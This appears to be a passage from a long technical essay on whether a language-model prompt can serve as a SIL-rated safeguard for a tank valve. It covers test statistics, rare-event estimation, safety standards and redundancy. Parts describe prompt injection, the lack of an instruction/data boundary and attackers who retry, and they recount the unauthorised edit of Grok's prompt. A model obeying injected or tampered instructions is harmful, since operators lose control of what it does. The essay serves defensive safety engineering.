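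Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish very high reliability. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight system whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure, which is more than a million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

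Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for some period without failure should give it only an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. Showing an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, unless other evidence already gives strong grounds for confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4 but also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

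### Where sample size stops being the obstacle

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their flight-system target would take 1,900 years for software that acts once a minute, but 16 days for software that acts once a month. They thought this exception was little help, because the systems that concerned them act many times a second.

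The tank fits the exception well. At ten hazardous requests a year, 2,995 requests would take 300 years to arrive. If we assume that a simulated request takes ten seconds and costs one cent, one computer could run them all in about eight hours for $30. A target of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests and cost $3,000, so the number of tests would no longer be a serious obstacle.

Cost becomes an obstacle again when demands are frequent. If a scheduling program requests the valve 1,000 times a day, the prompt would need a failure probability of about one in 36 million, which would take about 108 million tests without a failure to show. Those tests would cost more than $1 million, and the plant would have to pay for them again after each change to the prompt. Long tasks also raise the cost. At $5 each, 2,995 tests cost about $15,000.

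These tests cover only the model, its prompt and the surrounding software, so the transmitter and the valve need separate evidence. For a plant with few hazardous requests, the harder problem is showing that 2,995 simulated passes are as informative as 2,995 independent passes in real use.

### Do the tests resemble the plant?

Zhao distinguishes between testing to find faults and testing to estimate how often a system will fail. A 1984 study of IBM software found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Benchmarks of difficult cases are closer to fault-finding. They can expose many weaknesses without showing how much any of them matters at a particular site.

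To estimate the PFD, the engineers must draw their tests from the plant's real operational profile. In the earlier invented figures for the tank, one hazardous request in 200 gave the level in litres, and the model got half of these wrong. The resulting PFD was 0.0027. A random sample of 2,995 real requests would include about 15 in litres, and the model would almost certainly fail some of them. But if the engineers wrote every test with the level as a percentage, the model would have a 57 per cent chance of passing all 2,995. They would then claim a PFD below 0.001, although the actual PFD is nearly three times that limit.

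The plant's own records might not reveal the problem. Five years of logs would contain about 50 hazardous requests, and there is a 78 per cent chance that none would be in litres. According to Zhao, language-model services in general have this difficulty because important kinds of request can be rare, privacy rules limit what a company may keep, and users report only some failures.

Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when nobody can justify a single one. If the engineers knew only that requests in litres made up 0 to 2 per cent of the total, the cautious PFD would be about 0.01. More tests wouldn't improve that figure. The engineers would have to learn more about the plant or change the display so that it never shows litres.

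The failure rate can depend heavily on the choice of profile. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. It would fail 13 per cent of the time for a user who draws nine questions in ten from the easier set, and 41 per cent of the time for one who draws nine in ten from the harder set.

### Tests that repeat one another

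The zero-failure rule still applies when a model's answers are sampled randomly. If each test draws a new request from the profile and takes one answer, the test fails with a probability equal to the PFD, as the rule assumes. But sending the same request 3,000 times measures only that request's failure probability.

Real test sets often fall somewhere between these extremes. Few engineers would write 3,000 separate requests by hand. They might write 100 templates and have a program make 30 variants of each by changing names, levels and phrasing. If the model can handle one variant, it can probably handle the others. Suppose that the results for two variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation:

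3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) = 3,000 / 15.5 ≈ 194

The 3,000 passes count as only about 194 independent tests. By the zero-failure rule, they support a failure probability of roughly 1.5 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. At ten requests a year, 1.5 per cent is too high even for SIL 1.

Adding variants would hardly help, because with this correlation 100 templates can never be worth more than 200 independent tests. To match 2,995 independent tests, the engineers would need about 1,550 templates with 30 variants each, or 2,995 with one variant each. The correction is only approximate. The engineers also can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to compare, so they have to assume a value and justify it.

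Salako and Zhao analyse a similar problem, in which failures tend to follow one another. In their model, x is the PFD and λ is the chance that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The probability of passing n tests in a row is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. A system with that λ and a PFD of 0.01 would pass 2,995 tests about 5 per cent of the time, as often as a system with independent failures and a PFD of 0.001. If the engineers can't rule out this much clustering, their clean run supports a claim of a PFD no better than 0.01. Salako and Zhao applied their method to a nuclear protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

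### Who decides whether a test passed?

The zero-failure rule works only if the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, 2,995 recorded passes support only an upper bound of 0.2 per cent on the failure probability, twice the tank's limit. False alarms are less of a problem, because someone can check each reported failure by hand.

Zhao notes that human reviewers disagree with each other, and that language models used as graders tend to favour longer answers and their own writing. Comparing several graders can't reveal a bias they all share. Engineers need examples of failures to find out how many a grader misses, but a reliable model produces very few. They could write some themselves or take them from a weaker model, but those may be easier to spot than the reliable model's own.

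The tank example doesn't have most of these problems, because a short program can read the simulator's log and report any case where the model opened the valve above 90 per cent. But if the rule is that simple, similar code could block the command in the plant. The instruction "do not start the mixer if anyone might be inside" is much harder to grade, because someone must judge what the technician's messages implied.

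### Long conversations and new versions

A conventional protection system usually returns to the same starting state after each demand, but a language model that keeps a conversation open for a whole shift doesn't. One solution, based on Ladkin and Littlewood's treatment of software that resets at intervals, is to count everything between one reset and the next as a single input. The engineers would then have to test 2,995 complete shifts, or about 150,000 exchanges with realistic operators if each shift contained 50. Starting a new conversation for every valve request would be simpler, but the model would lose any useful context from earlier in the shift.

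Test results also apply only to the configuration, including the system prompt, that produced them. Zhao cites a study that found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that evidence "expires" when the model, its document collection or its tools change. They ask developers to document each change and retest whatever it affects.

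With a prompt, it is hard to tell what a change affects, so it is safest to repeat the whole test. That costs only $30, but the engineers need a new sample of requests each time. If they keep rewording the prompt until it passes the same 2,995 requests, they will have fitted it to those requests, and its score will no longer predict how it performs on others. A plant that rents its model over the internet must also get the supplier to keep the version fixed, or at least to announce changes. Even if the software stays the same, the test results can stop being valid, for instance when the plant hires operators who phrase their requests differently.

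### Getting more out of fewer tests

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system may need fewer tests. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, makes this precise without requiring a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor might state only 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement would give after the tests.

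Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let b be the limit that the plant needs to meet. With n independent tests and no failures, the worst case puts all the favourable probability at exactly ε and all the rest just above b. The final confidence is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the tank, b is 0.001. If ε is 0.0001 and the assessor starts 90 per cent confident, 830 clean tests bring the final confidence to 95 per cent. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs 3,270 tests, more than the ordinary rule requires, and one who starts at 10 per cent needs 5,710.

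The saving therefore depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. For conventional software, Salako and Zhao give the example of a developer who had to follow the strict requirements for SIL 3. Prompts have no comparable record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n similar products have all succeeded, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful prompts, that chance would be about 92 per cent. But counting each prompt as a success would first require showing that it failed on fewer than one request in 10,000, which takes 29,956 tests without a failure.

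Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. They find that without enough initial confidence, testing is futile, because even good results eventually lower the assessor's confidence. In some cases, a failure-free run gives less confidence than a run with a few failures, because a long failure-free run could come from either a reliable system or an unreliable one whose failures occur in rare, long clusters. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely.

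Importance sampling tackles rare failures more directly: the tester samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a forbidden answer in one of every ten replies, and each forbidden answer is 100,000 times more likely from the altered model than from the original, then the original fails about once in a million replies. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the altered model by adjusting the original's weights. In one set of tests, on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

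Their two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller one, 95 per cent of the estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. Each SIL band spans only a factor of 10. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which suppliers of the leading commercial models don't give their customers. If the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original is prone to, the estimate can be far too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in a failure.

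Both techniques are new, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy. Yang and colleagues' method also solves only part of the tank's problem, because it estimates how often the model fails on one fixed input. Most of the tank's invented PFD came from requests that the model got wrong half the time. Testers could measure that rate with a few dozen ordinary tests, but only if they knew that operators sometimes used litres.

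In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures on untested inputs. They estimate the probability of a bad answer for each test query and look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. Q(n) is the probability level that only one query in n exceeds, and they find that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

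Suppose one request in 10 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴. The base-10 logarithm of the threshold has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in size by a third. If it shrinks by another third each time requests become ten times rarer, one request in 1,000 will have a failure probability above 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 will have one above 6.5 per cent. The researchers fit a line to this trend using the ten highest values in their sample, then extend it to rarer requests.

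Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of 10 of the true value 86 per cent of the time for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts of the chance that at least one of many queries would produce a particular harmful answer were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test queries. Such forecasts can give a developer early warning of a problem, but they are too imprecise to place a safeguard in a SIL band.

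Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, and that the sample is large enough to show how the extremes behave. A sample of requests in percentages could produce a smooth, reassuring line without showing what happens with litres. Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method on a live service, where real queries would keep updating the forecast. The plant could do this with its logged requests, but with ten hazardous ones a year, the forecast would update slowly.

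### When an attacker chooses the demand

A PFD holds only if demands arrive in their usual mix, but an attacker can choose the worst demand every time. Zhao therefore recommends adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning for security claims. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the model fails on an input once in 1,000 tries, someone who can make 2,995 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of making it fail at least once.

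One could try to include attackers in the operational profile. *SCARCE* (2026) assumes that a fixed fraction of users are adversarial and estimates the chance of a policy violation in each turn of a conversation. This could work for attackers who keep behaving like those in the sample, but it can't give a dependable rate for attackers who switch methods when one fails or share the ones that succeed.

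In many conventional systems, a designer can rule out this kind of attack. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker gets an SQL database to run data as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

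According to David C, language models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". They predict the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train models to prioritize instructions, mark which text is data, and try to detect injection attempts. David C regards these methods as ways to make attacks harder. They impose a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently make, so he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

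This argument about how models work doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Training can make successful attacks rarer, since Claude Opus 4.6 followed none of the injected instructions in IH-Benchmark. But the researchers wrote those instructions in advance, and an attacker can keep trying new ones.

David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges. When the model reads text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. Designers should rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that follow fixed rules. Operators should log the model's actions and investigate failed tool calls, which may be early signs of an attack. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he says, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

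He also advises designers to assess the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. For the tank, that means setting the prompt's failure probability to 1 for any attack that reaches the model when the level is above 90 per cent. The trip, with its PFD of 0.01, is then the only protection. To stay within one overflow in 10,000 years, the plant could accept at most one such attack per century, and only if the attacker could not also disable the trip.

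## Would a low enough failure rate be sufficient?

Suppose the engineers collect realistic requests, the supplier freezes the model, nobody attacks the plant, and the model opens the tank's valve on no more than one hazardous request in 1,000. At ten such requests a year, that failure rate falls within SIL 1. But the plant can't claim even SIL 1 without also meeting IEC 61508's requirements for architecture and development.

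### Architectural constraints

IEC 61508 limits how far a designer may rely on a single device, however low its calculated failure rate. The limits guard against optimistic failure rates, which make the calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD) too low (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026). They depend on three properties of the equipment.

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults that a group of devices can have and still do its job. A single transmitter has a fault tolerance of zero. If either of two transmitters can trigger a trip on its own, the pair tolerates one fault. If any one of three can, the group tolerates two.

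The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of a device's failures that are either safe or detected in time. If λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss, then

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

A detected failure counts only if someone can repair it quickly enough or if the equipment goes to its safe state at once.

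The standard also sorts devices by how well engineers understand them. For a Type A device, engineers know all the ways it can fail, can predict what it will do after a fault, and have enough failure data. A device that doesn't meet all three conditions is Type B. Valves and switches are usually Type A, while controllers that run software are usually Type B because nobody can be certain of every way they might fail. The table gives the highest SIL that Type B devices can support.

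| Safe failure fraction | Single channel (no fault tolerance) | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60 to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90 to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The rules for Type A are less strict. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a SIL 2 function can use a single Type A valve with a safe failure fraction of 62 per cent, but it needs two pressure transmitters because a fraction of 85 per cent is too low for a single Type B transmitter.

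A language model would clearly be Type B. However, these tables govern random hardware failures, which occur at a constant rate in the reliability model behind IEC 61508, according to The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023). Strictly, the tables apply to the computers that run the language model, along with the transmitter and the valve. A plant that rents its model over the internet would need failure data for servers its staff have never seen. The model's wrong answers are systematic failures, so the tables apply to them only by analogy.

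Suppose operators make 1,990 harmless requests a year as well as the ten hazardous ones. If the model fails on one hazardous request in 1,000, it wrongly opens the valve 0.01 times a year, and no diagnostic detects these failures. The analogy then has the odd result that the safe failure fraction depends entirely on how often the model refuses harmless requests.

| Harmless requests refused | Needless refusals per year | Safe failure fraction | Highest SIL for a single channel |
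|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | Not allowed |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 67% | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 95% | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 99.95% | SIL 3 |

The model is equally dangerous in every row, but it scores better the more often it refuses for no reason. The same thing happens with real results. In the Singapore tests that gave models both the rules and the machine's state, Llama 3.1 8B allowed one unsafe command and denied 15 safe ones. If we treat these counts as rates, its safe failure fraction is 15/16, or 94 per cent, enough for a single channel at SIL 2. Mistral Small made one error of each kind, which gives 50 per cent and rules it out as a single channel. Llama scores higher even though Mistral Small could usually tell safe commands from unsafe ones and Llama could not.

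Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, noticed the same flaw in hardware. A manufacturer could raise a device's safe failure fraction by adding non-essential features that fail harmlessly. They suggested crediting only the dangerous failures that diagnostics detect:

DFF = λDD / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Both models would score zero on this measure, the diagnostic failure fraction. In a later paper, *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009), Lundteigen and Rausand call the safe failure fraction "an unnecessary concept", but conclude that designers may still need architectural constraints to compensate for systematic failures. If they are right, a model needs a second, independent channel more than a transmitter does, because all of the model's wrong answers are systematic failures. Whether another prompt or another model could be that channel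 is a separate question.

IEC 61508 has an alternative that ignores the safe failure fraction and allows a single device at SIL 1, if the manufacturer has extensive records of how the device has failed in service. Lundteigen cites the certification company exida, which suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. It would take 1,000 devices 3.4 years to reach that total. An upgrade to the hardware or software can invalidate the records.

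### Systematic capability

For software, the closest equivalent of these constraints is systematic capability, a rating from 1 to 4 of how confident an assessor can be that an element's systematic failures are under control at the corresponding SIL, provided users follow the element's safety manual. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, describes three routes for existing software: the developer followed IEC 61508 from the start, the software is proven in use, or an assessor examines software that was developed in another way.

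SIL 1 is fairly lenient. An independent person from the same department may carry out the assessment. For many techniques, the guide calls for only its lowest level of rigour, which can include black-box tests whose results the testers judge for themselves. The tank's prompt therefore doesn't need a mathematical proof.

The **compliant development** route begins with written requirements that are precise, unambiguous and testable. At SIL 1 and 2, the guide accepts carefully structured natural language, so the tank's sentence could probably pass once someone had filled in the missing details about the level reading. The guide also tells assessors to investigate when developers have repeatedly reworded a requirement, because this suggests that they had trouble agreeing on it. People who write prompts also reword them all the time, but often they already know what they want and are trying to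 get the model to do it reliably.

Each requirement also needs a unique label, and engineers should be able to trace any piece of code or test back to its requirement. They can trace the sentence about the valve to the overflow hazard and to the tests, but they can't identify the weights that implement it, whereas with a trip they could point to the lines of code.

The behaviour of ordinary safety software is also easier to define because its developers work in restricted languages. Lundteigen describes a safety controller from the engineering company ABB that lets developers write safety functions in a text-based programming language, but without loops or parallel execution. If a program breaks certain rules, the engineering workstation does not load it into the controller. No comparable tool can check an English sentence and guarantee what a model will do with it.

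If software has both safety and non-safety functions, the guide treats all of it as safety-related unless the developer can show that the functions are adequately independent. A general-purpose model uses the same weights to summarise an email and to decide about the valve, so the whole model would have to meet SIL 1. Lundteigen points out that the specification of an AI system is partly implicit in its training data, and that nobody can review the result as they would review conventional code. The plant could write, review and store its prompt in a compliant way, but it can't make the model's development compliant after the fact.

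A proven-in-use argument might seem easier to make for a popular hosted model, because it has answered far more requests than any valve controller. Its supplier can also count those requests precisely, which should help to meet the guide's requirement for auditable records of use. The guide accepts records of actual licence sales or downloads, but not bulk sales of untraceable licences, because nothing shows that anyone used them.

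The rest of the evidence is harder to assemble. The guide calls for a database of faults with an allowance for unreported ones, a fault density that is falling overall, configuration records for the whole period, and a pattern of use similar to the new one. Most people who use a hosted model don't use it to operate valves, and few report its mistakes in a form that an assessor could use. If the supplier has released several versions, the assessor needs a quantitative reason to combine their hours of operation. The tank's prompt is also part of the configuration, so that configuration has no operating history on the day it goes into service.

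With the same model and prompt, 100 plants could together build up such a record, reaching Annex D's 300,000 failure-free hours for SIL 1 in about four months. They would receive about 340 hazardous requests in that time, which agrees with the 341 failure-free tests calculated earlier. Meanwhile, the plants would have to rely on their trips and give the prompt no credit. Their operators and displays would have to be similar, and the supplier would have to leave the model unchanged. These conditions are demanding but feasible, and meeting them is probably the best chance a prompt has of satisfying the standard's software requirements.

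For conventional software, a developer can combine the routes. An old release may be proven in use, an assessor can examine the changes made since then, and the developer can follow IEC 61508 for all later work. This doesn't work as well for a retrained model, because training can alter billions of weights at once and there may be no short list of changes for the assessor to examine.

**Assessment of existing software.** This route is for software without enough operating history. In 2016, IEC published a separate specification on reusing such software. According to the Association's guide, the assessor needs full requirements for the new application, a design specification precise enough to check against them, and documented reviews and tests that cover all of the code. The developer must also identify every credible way the software could fail and deal with each one.

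An assessor could inspect an open-weight model's file and keep an exact copy. But the file is mostly numbers, and reading them would not show how the model treats a level given in litres. With a hosted model, the assessor usually can't inspect even the numbers.

Unneeded functions are another difficulty. The tank only needs software that compares a level with 90 per cent, but the model can also write poetry, translate Finnish and follow instructions in a maintenance log. Under the guide, developers can remove unneeded functions, disable them, isolate them, or test extensively to show that they don't interfere. A developer can't cleanly remove a model's tendency to follow instructions, and the tank's prompt depends on it anyway. That leaves extensive testing, with the limits already described.

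Whichever route the plant chooses, an existing software element also needs a safety manual. The manual must state the exact version, known problems, the assumptions behind safe use, the rules the user must follow, and what the element does when it detects a fault. The plant may supply some of the supporting evidence itself. According to the guide, nobody may use the element in a safety-related system without evidence to support an assessment.

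### Losing control of a prompt

Configuration control would be the easiest part of this process for a prompt to satisfy, but companies can get it wrong. Grok, a chatbot from the AI company xAI, answers users on the social network X. According to a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to its prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

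xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who made the edit got round it, according to the part of the statement carried by IT-Online. Users noticed the strange answers, and the problem lasted a few hours. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access or why the change initially went unnoticed. It wasn't the first such episode. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources that February.

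The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publication lets outsiders read the approved text, but it doesn't prove that the running system uses it. The 61508 Association also expects a developer to check the integrity of software and data when they reach the target system. A plant could do this cheaply with a short program that compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt with the approved one before each request, and keeps the valve closed if they differ. It would have caught an edit like the one to Grok's prompt, unless the same person could also change the approved fingerprint.

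Before anyone makes an authorised change to safety software, the guide requires an impact analysis that identifies the affected parts, the documents to update and the tests to repeat. If the change affects safety, the developers must return to the appropriate earlier stage of the lifecycle. Lundteigen gives the example of a new set point, which may mean revising the original hazard analysis.

For a reworded prompt, the analysis will nearly always show that the plant should repeat every test. The supplier of a hosted model may also change how it runs the model, for instance by storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The guide treats even a new optimisation setting in a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, as a significant modification. By the same reasoning, the supplier's change would require a full retest, so the plant's contract would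 have to cover such changes as well as new versions of the model.

### A broken instruction raises no alarm

Safety devices often reveal their own faults. Many transmitters report a reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a cut wire drops the current to zero, which the controller recognises as a fault. Safety software typically checks that its memory isn't corrupted, its code hasn't changed, and its steps run in the right order. A separate timer, called a watchdog, can shut the equipment down if the program stops responding.

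Similar checks would protect part of the tank's chain. They could detect an altered prompt, a missing level reading or a model that didn't answer in time. They wouldn't detect a model that received the right prompt and a reading of 95 per cent but wrote a correctly formatted command to open the valve. The surrounding software couldn't distinguish this from a valid command at 50 per cent. Only an action check that compares the command with the level could do that, and it would block the command instead of just raising an alarm.

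The plant could also test the model while it is in service. Every hour, a program could send a simulated hazardous request, with the valve disconnected from the model's reply, and raise an alarm if the model agreed to open the valve. Real hazardous requests arrive about every five weeks, so the hourly test would usually catch a lasting fault, such as a bad new version of the model, before the next real request. It would not catch the hypothetical fault with litres unless someone had thought to include litres in the test.

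Diagnostics also have to work fast enough. The guide requires designers to consider the process safety time, which is the time between a failure in the equipment or its controls and the accident that would follow if nothing intervened. If the tank overflows ten minutes after the valve opens, someone or something has to notice the error and close the valve within those ten minutes. Grok's users noticed its fault without taking special precautions because the answers were bizarre. But an operator who has just asked for the valve to open has no reason to suspect an error when it opens.

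### Do integrity levels suit software at all?

Some engineers would object to this whole approach. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system and software safety, argues that flawed requirements are the most important cause of software-related accidents, and that stricter development doesn't address them. Software can do exactly what its specification says and still contribute to a disaster, as the A320's control logic did at Warsaw. Leveson also doubts that anyone can attach a meaningful probability to unsafe behaviour by software, so 2,995 tests without a failure would not satisfy her.

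For the tank, this criticism concerns whether the instruction is right rather than whether the model follows it. If the inlet also supplied cooling water, a model that followed the instruction every time could let a reaction overheat. A language model might have an advantage over a trip here, because it could detect from an operator's description that a reaction was overheating and flag a possible problem with the rule. But the engineers would then have to specify when the model may set the rule aside. An operator could exploit this flexibility by falsely claiming that a supervisor had approved the request.

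Leveson wants engineers to identify unsafe actions for the whole system, including its operators, and to design against them from the start. An engineer taking this approach to the tank would look for a way to stop the valve from opening at 95 per cent, regardless of who or what sent the command. This makes a prompt harder to accept as the safeguard, even though Leveson rejects the numerical test the prompt was supposed to pass.

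Other engineers put more weight on argument and evidence. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) examines how assurance in software relates to a system's required integrity, which engineers typically express in figures such as failure rates. Engineers can connect the two with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case doesn't have to follow a fixed list of techniques, so engineers can use it to judge an unusual technology such as a prompt more fairly than they could with a table written for transmitters.

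A safety case for the tank could claim that the model receives a current level reading, that the approved prompt is in force, and that the model obeys it on at least 999 in 1,000 hazardous requests. The plant could support the first two claims with ordinary code that a reviewer can read, but it would have only test results and operating records for the third. If the reviewer asked why the model should also obey on a request unlike any in the tests, the plant would have no good answer. With an action check, it could show the reviewer the line of code that compares the level with 90 per cent. A safety case might therefore support a modest claim for a prompt, but the plant would still need evidence that the model obeys on requests unlike those it tested.

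The history of safety software suggests these objections may not be permanent. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Hardwired relays were easier to understand, while software faults could go unnoticed for years and software was easy to alter. From the 1990s, the industry found ways to use the controllers safely, with restricted programming languages, certified function libraries, better diagnostics and strict change control. Each of these made the software easier to check, usually by limiting what programmers could do. A plant could similarly limit operators' requests and the model's replies, but it would lose much of the free-form conversation it wanted a language model for.

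## Do several prompts or a second model add up to a safeguard?

An engineer whose prompt fails too often might try to combine several weak layers. The plant could repeat the instruction throughout the input, ask the model the same question several times and take a vote, or have a second model check each command before it reaches the valve. Suppose the first model wrongly opens the valve on 5 per cent of hazardous requests, and the checker wrongly approves 5 per cent of them. If the two fail independently, both fail on

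0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 per cent of hazardous requests. The checker would then make wrong openings 20 times rarer, and the pair would be well within the 0.9 per cent that SIL 1 allows at ten hazardous requests a year. A third such layer would bring the figure to 1 in 8,000, far better than the tank's target of 1 in 1,000.

Repeating the instruction doesn't add a layer of protection, because the model still gives one answer. Repetition can change how often that answer is wrong, as the reminder in OffTopicEval did, so the failure rate has to be measured again. Voting and checking produce more than one answer, so their value depends on how often those answers are wrong at the same time.

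### Shared failures limit the gain

Engineers who duplicate hardware often allow for common cause failure with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats the other layer too, and that the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.2, this gives 0.01 + 0.0016 = 0.0116, or about 1.2 per cent. The second layer makes wrong openings about 4 times rarer instead of 20 times rarer, and the pair no longer meets SIL 1.

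Adding more layers of the same kind barely helps. A third layer removes most of the remaining 0.0016 but does not reduce the shared 0.01, so no number of layers can cut the failure rate of a single layer by more than a factor of 1/β, or 5. Three such layers could reach the tank's target only if they shared no more than about 1.8 per cent of their failures.

### Some requests are harder than others

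The beta-factor model doesn't explain where shared failures come from. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that they can arise even when the layers have no contact with each other. They considered programs that different people write independently from one specification. Let q(x) be the share of such programs that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability q(x)², so over all inputs

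P(both fail) = Σ P(x) × q(x)² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult. Otherwise, multiplying their failure rates underestimates the chance that they fail together.

If a model always fails on 5 per cent of hazardous requests and never fails on the rest, its average failure rate is 0.05. Two independent attempts would both fail at a rate of 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, but the variance across requests adds 0.0475. The joint failure rate is therefore still 0.05, and asking the model more times does not lower it.

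The earlier invented figures for the tank fall between these extremes. The model got half of the requests in litres wrong. It could have an even chance of getting each one wrong, or it could always get the same half wrong and the rest right. The next table compares the two cases when the plant asks the model several times, in a new conversation each time.

| Rule for opening the valve | PFD if each request in litres has an even chance | PFD if half of them always fool the model |
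|---|---|---|
| One answer says open | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| At least two of three say open | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Both of two say open | 0.0013 | 0.0025 |
| All five of five say open | 0.00016 | 0.0025 |

A majority vote hardly helps, whether the model's answers to the same request vary or it always gets the same requests wrong. The vote corrects occasional slips, but on a request that the model gets wrong 60 per cent of the time, a vote of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time. Keeping the valve closed if any one answer is a refusal works much better when the answers vary, and five answers would then meet the tank's target, but this rule achieves almost nothing if the model always gets the same requests wrong.

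A test with one answer per request can't distinguish the two cases, so the engineers would have to repeat individual requests. When the small models in the Singapore tests had the rules and the machine's state, they usually gave the same answer all five times, which suggests that repetition would have corrected few of their mistakes. Requiring five answers to agree also increases the number of safe failures. If each answer to a harmless request has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a refusal, the tank's needless refusals rise from about 20 a year to nearly 100.

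### Independently written programs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple missile-defence system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random cases.

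Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. That is about ten times the 126 or so shared failures expected from their individual failure rates if the programs had failed independently.

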